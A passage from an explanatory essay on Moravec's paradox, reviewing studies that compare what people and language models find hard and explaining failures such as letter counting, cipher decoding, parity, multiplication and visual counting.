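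The reasoning systems Moravec praised, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, worked with explicit symbols and rules, so he was comparing tasks that are easy for people with tasks that were easy for that kind of software. Later writers extended the claim to AI in general and predicted that AI would master scientific research before it could fold clothes.

### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan replies that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would mean taking a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI, and checking whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. AI researchers instead judge from the tasks that interest them. Tasks fall into four groups, depending on whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, and he argues that the ones researchers choose come mostly from two of these groups.

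| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers are interested in football, which is hard for AI, because people show that it can be done, and in web search, which is hard for people, because it saves so much work. Programmers solve tasks that are easy for both, like measuring brightness, every day without anyone remarking on it. Few serious researchers try to predict hit songs, which is hard for both, because there has been almost no progress. If everyone ignores the tasks that people and AI find equally easy or hard, the remaining tasks will look like a paradox.

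Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and AI, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for AI. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where *a* and *d* count the tasks that are easy for both and hard for both, and *b* and *c* count the two mixed groups. This gives (1,600 − 100)/2,500 = +0.6, a fairly strong agreement. Now suppose that researchers keep all the mixed tasks but only two from each of the other groups. The correlation becomes (4 − 100)/144 = −0.67, although nothing about people or AI has changed.

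Adding tasks can also raise the correlation. Suppose a collection has 1,000 tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as tic-tac-toe, and 1,000 that are hard for both, such as building a shell around a star. If only 10 tasks are easy for people but hard for AI, and another 10 are the opposite, the correlation is +0.98. There is no correct figure for "all tasks", because nobody can say what a fair sample of them would be, so any measured correlation describes the tasks that the researchers chose.

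Benchmark designers select tasks in a similar way when they keep only those that current models fail. In the first example, this leaves the 40 tasks that are hard for both people and AI and the 10 that are hard only for AI. If the designers also want tasks that people find easy, as SimpleBench's creators did, only the 10 remain. The AI fails all of them, even though it could do 40 of the 50 tasks on the original list that people find easy. The benchmark shows that a gap exists, which is all that Chollet's criterion requires, but it can't show how common such gaps are.

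This kind of selection can also make the next model look better than it is. Suppose one model misses 10 of 100 human-easy questions and the designers keep only those 10. A second model that is no better overall, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would get about nine of them right, so the score would rise from 0% to about 90%. This can't explain the history of ARC-AGI-1, where one model after another did badly for five years, but it is a risk with small sets of trick questions.

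Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. He says programs like STRIPS reasoned well only in closed domains with fully stated rules and failed on real problems, which require common sense. Since common sense is supposed to be hard for AI, reasoning in general can't have been easy for it. He speculates that a machine may not be able to learn abstract reasoning without the skills it builds on. One of his examples of reasoning that AI has not mastered, scientific research, is less convincing now that AI systems have proved major theorems. Still, a computer can check a proof, and Narayanan suggests that the lack of such checks holds AI back in fields like law.

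Narayanan's best evidence against using Moravec's paradox as a forecast is computer vision. It was a standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became good at recognising objects. The main ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book. Anyone who relied on the paradox would have failed to predict this progress, and Narayanan warns that the same could happen with robots.

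### More errors on harder tasks, but some on easy ones

In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of difficulty concordance, their term for the degree to which a model's errors rise with the difficulty people see in a task. Moros-Daval (2025), who co-wrote the study, summarises it in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* The team tested three families of language models on five benchmarks, with tasks such as simple arithmetic and geography questions. Each family included raw models and models trained further to follow instructions.

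The models generally made more errors on tasks that people consider harder, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts. But they also made errors on the easiest ones. Moros-Daval gives the example of models that seemed able to add 50-digit numbers but got "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. According to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, the newest models had improved on hard tasks but not on easy ones. The team concluded that there was no "safe zone" of simple tasks in which users could trust a model completely.

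The press release fairly describes the lack of improvement on easy tasks as a growing mismatch with people's expectations, but lower concordance does not mean that a model has become worse. Suppose an old model gets 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones right, and its successor gets 95% and 80%. The successor's errors depend much less on difficulty, yet it is at least as good on both. The 5% of easy tasks that both models get wrong should worry users.

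The study is out of date as a description of what models can do. It mainly tested the GPT (up to GPT-4), LLaMA and BLOOM families, though the team reported similar problems with OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its distinction between making fewer errors on easy tasks and making none is still useful for interpreting later results.

### Comparing kinds of task

Several later studies examine whether the kinds of task people do badly are also the ones models do badly. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave people and nine language models the same tasks in several languages: sorting texts into categories, ranking search results by relevance and rating how similar two sentences are. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, and runs from −1 for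 opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

With 19 combinations, a correlation of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the true relation could be almost absent or very strong. The human scores are also rough, because each comes from 20 to 50 examples and, in languages other than English, from a single person. All the testers were male co-authors aged 20 to 35. The tasks also use different scoring formulas, so some of the agreement may come from formulas that tend to produce high or low scores for both people and AI.

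Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, chose sentences that psychologists already knew to be difficult. The sentences covered seven structures, four of them types of garden-path sentence, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted. The researchers gave each sentence and a question about it to ten people and 31 models. The people saw the sentence one word at a time, with 400 milliseconds per word, couldn't go back, and had five seconds to answer.

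People got 28.3% of the questions right. When GPT-5 used little reasoning, it got 46.8% right on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the other three structures. In general, the larger a model was, the more closely its order of difficulty matched people's. o4-mini's order matched most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. With seven structures, it means the two orders differ by only two swaps of neighbours. A random order would match at least that closely about once in 300 tries, so 31 random orders would have about a 10% chance of including such a match. The steady rise with model size, which appeared in most of the model families, is better evidence than the best single result.

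The human scores also reflect more than grammar. On sentences like the one about the deer, people gave the expected answer, that the man did not hunt it, 13.3% of the time. When the researchers reordered the sentence to remove the trap, people still gave that answer only 19.1% of the time. Most people evidently thought it reasonable to infer that a man hunting near a deer was hunting that deer.

Amouyal and colleagues found that models share human difficulties most clearly when they are neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak model does badly on both a tricky sentence and its plain version, and a very strong one does well on both. GPT-5 correctly answered every question about sentences such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", while people answered 36.9% correctly. As a model approaches a perfect score on a set of tasks, its results no longer show which tasks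 are harder for it.

The laboratory chores in *Artificial Effort* look more like examples of Moravec's paradox. Each model saw eight tasks as screenshots and had 20 attempts at each.

| Task | Average score of the 23 models |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Finding two numbers in a grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding digits into letters with a key | 94.1% |
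| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Copying distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of symbols and spaces | 37.0% |
| Counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Solving a 6 × 6 Sudoku | 25.0% |

This reverses economists' traditional ranking of addition and counting zeros. But the study tested no people, and counting the zeros among 150 digits without a mistake takes some care. Sudoku, which involves reasoning as well as reading a grid, came last. The models also had a limit of 2,048 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and a run that exceeded it counted as wrong.

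Performance also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly in 85% of its attempts, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. People find these chores hard partly because they are boring, and payment can offset the boredom. Promising the models 50 cents per correct answer had no detectable effect.

### Comparing single questions

A model may find the same kinds of task hard as people do without failing on the same questions. An earlier garden-path study, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), found that models of almost any size agreed well with people on the ranking of sentence types by average accuracy. But larger models agreed with people noticeably better than smaller ones on the ranking of all the individual sentences.

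The most recent comparison of single questions, *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), uses Dutch puzzles in which three clues all lead to one word. The clues for *advocaat*, for instance, describe a football coach, an egg-based drink and a lawyer. Three native speakers tried each of the 200 test puzzles, and 54% of their answers were right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% at its maximum reasoning setting.

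| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 72.5% | 21.3% |
| One | 47 | 90.4% | 33.3% |
| Two | 53 | 93.4% | 41.5% |
| All three | 57 | 95.3% | 55.8% |

Both models did better on the puzzles that more people solved. About half of Sol's errors were on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, which make up just over a fifth of the set. Sol still got nearly three-quarters of those 43 right, and it missed almost 5% of the puzzles that all three people solved. Van Noord and Voors looked through the 43 puzzles and found no single reason for Sol's advantage. Both people and models found common words more easily, which explains some of the agreement.

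"Nobody" here means none of just three people. If 30% of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, there is about a one-in-three chance that three random speakers will all fail, so many of the 43 puzzles are probably not very hard.

Agreement was weaker on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people's success on 400 of them with that of four model setups: Qwen3.5-27B, and gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. The rank correlation between people and each setup was only 0.30 to 0.34. The correlation between setups was higher, at 0.49 to 0.82, but this is to be expected because three of the four used the same model.

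Yet people and models often went wrong in similar ways. Both tended to use a simpler rule than the correct one, or a rule that fitted only some of the examples. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle. Given one of each, the classifiers rated the model's error as more model-like 65–69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So people and models can make similar mistakes on different puzzles, and knowing what kinds of mistakes a model makes doesn't tell us which puzzles it will get wrong.

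Exam questions provide much larger human samples. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used medical licensing questions, each answered by more than 300 students, along with English reading tests and the SAT. They treated 21 models as another group of students and estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers. The rank correlation between these estimates and the difficulty for students was between 0.13 and 0.39.

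These correlations are low mainly because the models made so few errors that the questions differed little in difficulty for them. On about three-quarters of the medical questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, and the same was true of 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. Questions that were easy for students but that most models got wrong were very rare, making up no more than 1.3% of the easiest third in any exam. A weak correlation can therefore mean that nearly everything is easy for the models, rather than that they fail at what people find easy.

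Some tasks that most people find easy are hard for AI. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles with spelling constraints. More than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed each of them about 98% of the time. These were the most extreme cases, and across the larger set, difficulty for people and for models was moderately related.

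The link between what people find hard and what AI finds hard seems to disappear in marking students' short answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no dependable link between how much human markers disagree about a question and how reliably models mark it. Human markers may disagree because the marking scheme is vague, while a model may make mistakes because of a child's spelling.

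### Agreement that comes from bad questions

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports the strongest agreement on single questions. Arthur gave 120 people and eight models 160 short stories with the middle missing, and asked which of two explanations fitted better. After adjusting for text length, he found a correlation of 0.67 between human accuracy on a story and the share of models that got it right. People got 82.5% right on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur thinks this is evidence that the models had not memorised the answers, since they would then have made few mistakes.

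Some of the agreement between people and models may come from stories whose official answer is doubtful or mistaken. With two options, random guessing gives 50%, so a score of 47.8% means that people chose the "wrong" explanation about as often as the right one. When the official answer is flawed, sensible people and models will both lose marks, and the correlation will rise even though neither found the question hard.

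Wrong official answers can greatly raise the correlation between human and model results. Suppose that 10 of 100 questions have a wrong official answer, and that a person and a model are both marked wrong on all 10. On the other 90, each gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The correlation between their results over all 100 questions is then about 0.47, although they don't find the same questions hard. El Assadi and colleagues found questions in their own material that would have this effect, such as one that requires a single emotion for "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous". To measure shared difficulty, researchers should therefore check the questions that both people and models miss before interpreting the correlation.

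### Do models think longer about what takes people longer?

When models write out their reasoning, researchers can also compare its length with the time people take. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes the 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues that started this debate. On seven kinds of reasoning task, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on problems that took people longer. The correlation was 0.97 between the averages for the seven tasks, but only 0.57 on average between problems of the same kind, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

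Critics responded in 2026. Ivan Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of gpt-oss-120b and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also pointed out that models write at length about problems as trivial as 2 + 2, and suspected that the models had learned to be wordy. Marin Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike but work quite differently. De Varda's group replied that they were claiming a similarity in the amount of thinking, not in the mechanism.

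Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on six tasks at low, medium and high effort settings. The correlation between the averages for the six tasks was about 0.89 at every setting, and correlations within single tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Hu and Wang conclude that models learn in training how much to write about each problem. But the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and didn't change it at all on arithmetic, so the correlations would be expected to stay the same.

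The arithmetic results are more informative. People take longer when a sum involves carrying or has three numbers instead of two, and the models wrote more in 47 of 48 comparisons of this kind. The three effort settings gave nearly the same output, so there are closer to 16 separate comparisons than 48, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to general wordiness.

Long questions take longer to read and also prompt longer answers, which could also explain the correlations, so Arthur held the length of the text constant. The correlations for seven reasoning models were then between 0.23 and 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that he asked to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, but its difference from DeepSeek-R1 was too small to be reliable. Averaging 25 answers to each question raised gpt-oss-20b's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, since the length of any one answer is partly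 random.

On balance, the length of a model's reasoning follows human response time to some extent. This is only weak evidence about errors, though, because a model can reason for longer on the sums that slow people down and still get all of them right.

### Predicting what students find hard

Whether a model can predict which questions students will find hard is separate from whether it gets those questions wrong itself. A model could make the same mistakes as students without being able to predict which questions are difficult for them, or it could answer everything correctly and still predict exactly where students struggle.

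Li and colleagues showed models exam questions with their answers and asked how difficult each question was. The models' predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with students' actual results. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. Asking models to answer like a weak student hardly helped, because it typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

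Lugoloobi and Russell were able to read how hard people find tasks from models' internal values, but they did so by fitting a formula to known difficulties, while Li's group asked the models. The two results may not conflict, because a model may contain information about difficulty that it doesn't use when asked.

The models were not much better at judging difficulty for themselves. Given a question it got wrong and one it got right, a model had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 did so 67% of the time. Asking a model how hard a task is therefore gives little warning that it will fail.

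### What agreement on average allows

Apart from the laboratory chores, which had no human scores, none of these studies found that tasks get easier for models as they get harder for people. This is evidence against the popular version of Moravec's paradox for text and puzzles. It does not refute what Moravec himself wrote, because none of the tests involved walking or handling objects, and few involved seeing.

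A positive correlation lets testers predict results for groups of tasks. If people do much worse on one set of questions than on a similar set, a model that makes a fair number of errors will probably do worse on it too. Sol's errors were concentrated in the hardest Dutch puzzles, which suggests that testers can use human difficulty to decide where to look for failures first. The prediction is most reliable for broad averages. De Varda's correlation fell from 0.97 for whole tasks to 0.57 for single problems, and METR's close fit between human time and model success also weakens within single task sets.

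The correlation doesn't guarantee how the AI will do on any particular task. In the invented example with a correlation of +0.6, the AI still failed 10 of the 50 tasks that people found easy. A correlation also measures the order of difficulty, not the level of success, so a model that gets 60% of the easiest tasks right can match the human order as closely as one that gets 99%. For anyone who relies on a model for easy work, the error rate on easy tasks matters more. Sol's was 4.7% on the puzzles that all three people solved. If its errors were independent, Sol would complete 20 such tasks without a mistake only about 38% of the time.

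Results from other models may be a better guide than human difficulty to how hard a task is for a model, since models' results matched one another more closely than they matched people's on both the ARC puzzles and the spelling puzzles. But the best evidence about a particular task still comes from running the model on it several times.

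## Why language models fail at tasks that are trivial for people or programs

Running a model on a task shows whether it fails, but not why. Knowing the cause helps predict where else the model will fail and whether a simple change, such as letting it write out its steps, would fix the problem. Researchers have found several causes, and a single failure often has more than one.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

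A person counting the *r*s in "strawberry" can look at each of the ten letters. GPT-4 receives the word as three tokens, *str*, *aw* and *berry*, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). Each token enters the network as a list of numbers that represents the whole chunk, with no separate entry for each letter. To count correctly, the model must have learned from its training text that *str* contains one *r* and *berry* two. It also has to learn the same spelling many times, because capital letters, spaces and punctuation change how a word splits into tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has 11 tokens for forms of "apple".

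Copying a word is easy as long as the model can repeat the tokens it has just read. It gets harder when the copy needs different tokens, for example when the user wants the word in capitals or with a hyphen between the letters.

Rabe and his co-authors tested how much the hidden spelling matters by training two versions of a small model on the same text in the same order. In one version, they added information about each token's spelling to the list of numbers that represents it. This raised the model's accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Hidden spelling is therefore a cause of these errors, but the improved model still got nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong.

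Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested whether tokens also explain the errors of larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, using 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 letters. If they do, a model's accuracy should depend on how each word splits into tokens. Accuracy at counting a letter hardly depended on this. The correlation between a right answer and the number of tokens in the word was only −0.05 on average, compared with −0.31 for the number of times the letter appeared. Accuracy at finding where a letter first occurs fell as the token containing it got longer, with a correlation of −0.23. GPT-4o got 89% of the letter counts right but only about 64% of the positions. Models apparently learn which letters a token contains more easily than they learn the order of those letters.

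The weak result for counting doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause of the models' mistakes, though. The models received every word in the test as tokens, so the test only compares different ways of splitting words. It can't show how well the same models would count if they read single letters.

A model that reasons before answering can count the letters in a word by first spelling it out, which puts each letter in its own token. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a test for language models, treats a question about the number of letters in a recalled word as faulty because it asks the model for something "it cannot see", but adds that thinking can help. For strong reasoning models, tokenization now mostly just adds a step, which a model may still skip if the question looks trivial.

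### Common answers and rare ones

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that training a model to predict text should affect its performance even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. It predicts that models will do better when the right answer is common text and when the task itself is common.

"Embers of Autoregression" tests whether a language model's accuracy depends on how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. One of its tests uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A program can easily decode such a message by moving every letter back. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

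A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the coded letters, as the model reads them, favour the right answer over a more ordinary sentence by 50 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common in text. If the model combines the two, the odds are 20 to 1 against the right answer. Taking account of how common words are helps in reading bad handwriting, where the letters are uncertain and the most likely word is usually correct, but it causes errors when the code's rule determines every letter.

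The cipher also shows the effect of how common a task is. A shift of 13 appears over 100 times as often on the internet as a shift of 12, although the two are equally easy for a program. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English of about the right length, as one would expect from a system that relies on likely text. Similarly, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6 rather than 490.2.

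*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect was smaller but still present in o1, which OpenAI had trained to solve problems by reasoning. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. It got 99.9% of these acronyms right and 100% of ordinary ones, but used far more tokens on the rare kind. When the researchers made the tasks harder, a gap in accuracy between common and rare versions reappeared. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

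Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, separated a model's preferences from the evidence in the message. They gave three small open models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Their method treats the score that a model gives each shift as

score = preference + evidence from the letters + noise.

Random letters conceal no message, so they give no reason to choose one shift over another, and averaging a model's probabilities over many strings isolates its preference. A model with no preference would give each of the 26 shifts a probability of about 3.8%. All three models clearly favoured some shifts, and the favoured shifts differed from model to model. The experiment shows that these preferences exist, but not how often they are strong enough to override a real message.

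Some evidence suggests that bigger models rely less on how common the numbers in a problem are. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked seven Qwen2.5 models for products up to 99 × 99 and compared their accuracy with how often the numbers appear in a large collection of web text. The rank correlation fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. Sato interprets this as a shift from memorising products to calculating them. The largest model's mistakes would fit this, but it got 98.6% of the products right, and with so few errors any correlation would be weak.

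The cipher results for large models stop at o1, which is two years old. Its successors probably decode more of the unlikely messages. Whatever the effect's present size, if a model does well on ordinary examples, a tester should also try ones whose right answer looks odd.

### Too much work for one pass

Each time a language model writes a token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. A short program can repeat a step as often as the input requires, but a model that must answer immediately has to fit the whole calculation into those layers. If it writes intermediate results first, each new token gives it another pass, and it can read the earlier results in its own text.

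The standard example is parity, the task of determining whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. People can do this by counting, and a program can do it in one line. Sato found that GPT-5.2, without tools, correctly classified every string of up to four digits but classified 11000 as odd. When told to give only the answer, it also multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 100 too low.

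Parity is difficult because changing any one digit changes the answer, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure this property as the number of digits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of a given length.

| Question about the string | Average for 5 digits | Average for 101 digits |
|---|---|---|
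| Is the first digit a one? | 1 | 1 |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | 1.9 | 8 |
| Is the number of ones odd? | 5 | 101 |

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can represent parity in principle. But Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long strings, any transformer that does so in one pass is fragile, meaning that a tiny change to its adjustable values changes many of its answers. Such a solution is hard to find by training, which makes small changes to those values. In their experiments with strings of 4 to 30 digits, the fragility rose steadily with length for parity and barely changed for the less sensitive questions. The proof concerns very long strings and a simpler design than a chatbot's, so it doesn't show at what length GPT-5.2 should start to fail.

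Written steps remove the difficulty. For 11000, a model can keep a running answer:

1. After 1, the number of ones is odd.
2. After 11, it is even.
3. After 110, 1100 and 11000, it is still even.

When a model works out parity in written steps, each step depends only on the previous answer and the next digit, however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a model to write these steps, it was no longer fragile, even with strings of around 300 digits. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, calculate an upper limit on the error of an idealised learner. For parity in one pass, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the string, but with written steps it grows only in proportion to the length. A growing upper limit doesn't prove that the errors grow, but the result also suggests that written steps help. Amiri, Huang and colleagues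 (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove the minimum number of written steps that a simplified transformer needs for various tasks.

Long multiplication has a similar problem in the middle of the answer. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the last digit depends on a single pair of digits, while the fourth from the right depends on four pairs, plus whatever carries over from the columns to its right. Bai and colleagues examined how their failed network, the one trained only on questions and answers, learned each digit. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between.

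In the network that succeeded, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text, and the second layer retrieved the results needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues then trained the design that had failed to also predict the running sum for each column, and it learned to multiply without ever seeing written steps. The network had therefore been large enough to multiply, but ordinary training had failed to find the solution.

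*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty models have with multiplication to how the numbers are laid out. When they are written on a single line, digits that must be combined are far apart. If they are laid out on a grid instead, as children do on squared paper, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable values can do the multiplication. That network is built around the method for multiplication, so it is closer to a conventional program than to a chatbot. But it supports the view that the arithmetic is simple and that the difficulty comes partly from how the numbers are presented to the model.

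For the models of 2026, this cause applies mainly when they answer without reasoning. Mohsenvand's test showed that the leading models can multiply 20-digit numbers when they reason at length. However, small errors have more chances to accumulate in long reasoning. Reasoning does not always help with short tasks, either. In January 2026, Sato found that GPT-5.2 often misjudged whether a short string of parentheses was balanced, even with its reasoning mode on. This may be partly because a single token can contain several parentheses.

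### Seeing the objects but naming the wrong number

A model that accepts images cuts them into small squares and turns these into tokens that its language network can process. In Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, each token covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. This probably makes it hard to locate small objects exactly, for the same reason that long text tokens make it hard to locate a letter. But several studies of counting suggest that models often have the information they need and fail to turn it into the right word.

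Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch so they knew exactly what was in its training data. The model learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures of black and white stones on a Go board never showed more than 49 black stones. Each stone filled one square of the image, so no stone was split between tokens.

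| Number to count | In text | In pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 100% right | 100% right |
| 50–99 | 100% right | 0% right |

The model couldn't produce the number of stones when there were 50 or more, even though its visual part had recorded where every stone was. The researchers fitted a simple formula to predict, from the internal values for each square, whether it held a black stone. Adding up the predictions gave the correct total even for 120 stones. The model could also say whether a picture and a line of text contained the same number of items. For numbers from 50 to 99, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

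The model's training never linked a picture to the word for 50 or any higher number, so its failure is unsurprising. More interestingly, knowing how to count in text did not help, whereas a child who can count 60 beads can count 60 stones without a separate lesson. The model's counting in text was also limited to numbers from its training, and it collapsed at 100, the first number beyond them.

Pang and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. They chose this model because the other open models they tried could not count reliably even below ten. It made some errors in seeing the stones, but most of its failures again came in the last step.

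El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, found a similar result in four smaller open models shown one to nine simple objects. When a model gave the wrong number, they could often read the right one from its internal values. They could also use those values to predict mistakes, and asking the model again when they predicted one raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. Pushing the values towards the right number improved the answers, while pushing them in a random direction made the answers worse. This shows that the values influence the answer, but it does not offer a way to fix mistakes, because the researchers had to know the right number first.

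Other things in a picture can also cause a model to miscount. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports that models attended to the right objects but still miscounted them when there were competing cues.

All of these experiments required access to a model's internals, so they covered only open models, most of them small. The leading commercial systems may fail for other reasons. Some count objects in images better, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in *Artificial Effort*, but still much less reliably than they count in text. One plausible reason is that text full of numbers is plentiful, while few captions state exactly how many objects a crowded picture contains.

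### A model that solves hard puzzles but not easy ones

The journalist Aatish Bhatia built a small model to show how gaps in training can produce strange failures. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, used the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid with one empty space until they are in order. It can be set up as a language:

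1. The vocabulary has 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty space, and a full stop that means "solved".
2. Each "sentence" begins with 16 tokens that describe the starting board.
3. The remaining tokens say which tile moves at each step, and the full stop ends the sentence.

Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with a conventional program, and trained a network of the same type as ChatGPT's to predict the next token in the boards and solutions, written as text. The network saw no other text. He then tested it on 3,000 new boards. It made the same moves as the program on 2,996, solved two by a different route and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

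When given a sliding-tile board that was one move from being solved, the model made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The model did nearly perfectly on well-scrambled boards but got much worse as the boards became easier, whereas people learn to solve easy boards before hard ones. The model struggled with easy boards because it was trained on random ones, which are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million random boards can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so there is a 72% chance that the million training boards included none.

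The model had seen easy positions a million times, because every solution passes through a board that is one move from finished. But it had seen them only at the end of a long list of moves, never as starting boards. This difference would not affect a program that looks only at where the tiles are. The model had evidently learned to continue solutions that start from a scrambled board, which on random boards looks the same as knowing how to solve the puzzle.

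Commercial models learn from far more varied text, so they are unlikely to have such a clear-cut gap. But the experiment fits Kordi and colleagues' finding that training on hard questions does not reliably help with easy ones. It also suggests that gaps may occur in trivial cases, some of which may be rarer in training text than difficult ones because people rarely write down what everyone finds obvious.

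Bhatia's model only imitated a teacher. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. If Bhatia had let his model play from easy boards and had a program check whether it solved them, the model would have had a chance to correct its mistakes. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic and much of coding, and less well in fields like law, as Narayanan suggested.

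If this explanation is right, abilities should grow fastest where practice problems are plentiful and a program can mark the answers. Progress in mathematics and o1's improvement on rare tasks both fit this prediction, but neither is a clean test. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning and also had it write out its reasoning, and either change could have helped. The explanation also implies that failures on software-easy tasks should be simple to fix once developers notice them, because a short program can generate and mark as many examples as they need. The failures that remain will tend to involve tasks that nobody thought to practise.

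### Uneven skill or a human yardstick

Researchers call the uneven boundary of AI ability the jagged frontier, and some speak of "jagged intelligence". In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sees this unevenness as a sign of weak generalisation, meaning that what a model learns on one problem does not carry over well to similar ones. She argues that skill at one thing is often a good guide to skill at related things in people, but not in AI.

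One of Mitchell's examples is a school math problem to which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, whatever the size of the five kiwis. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details than on the originals. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

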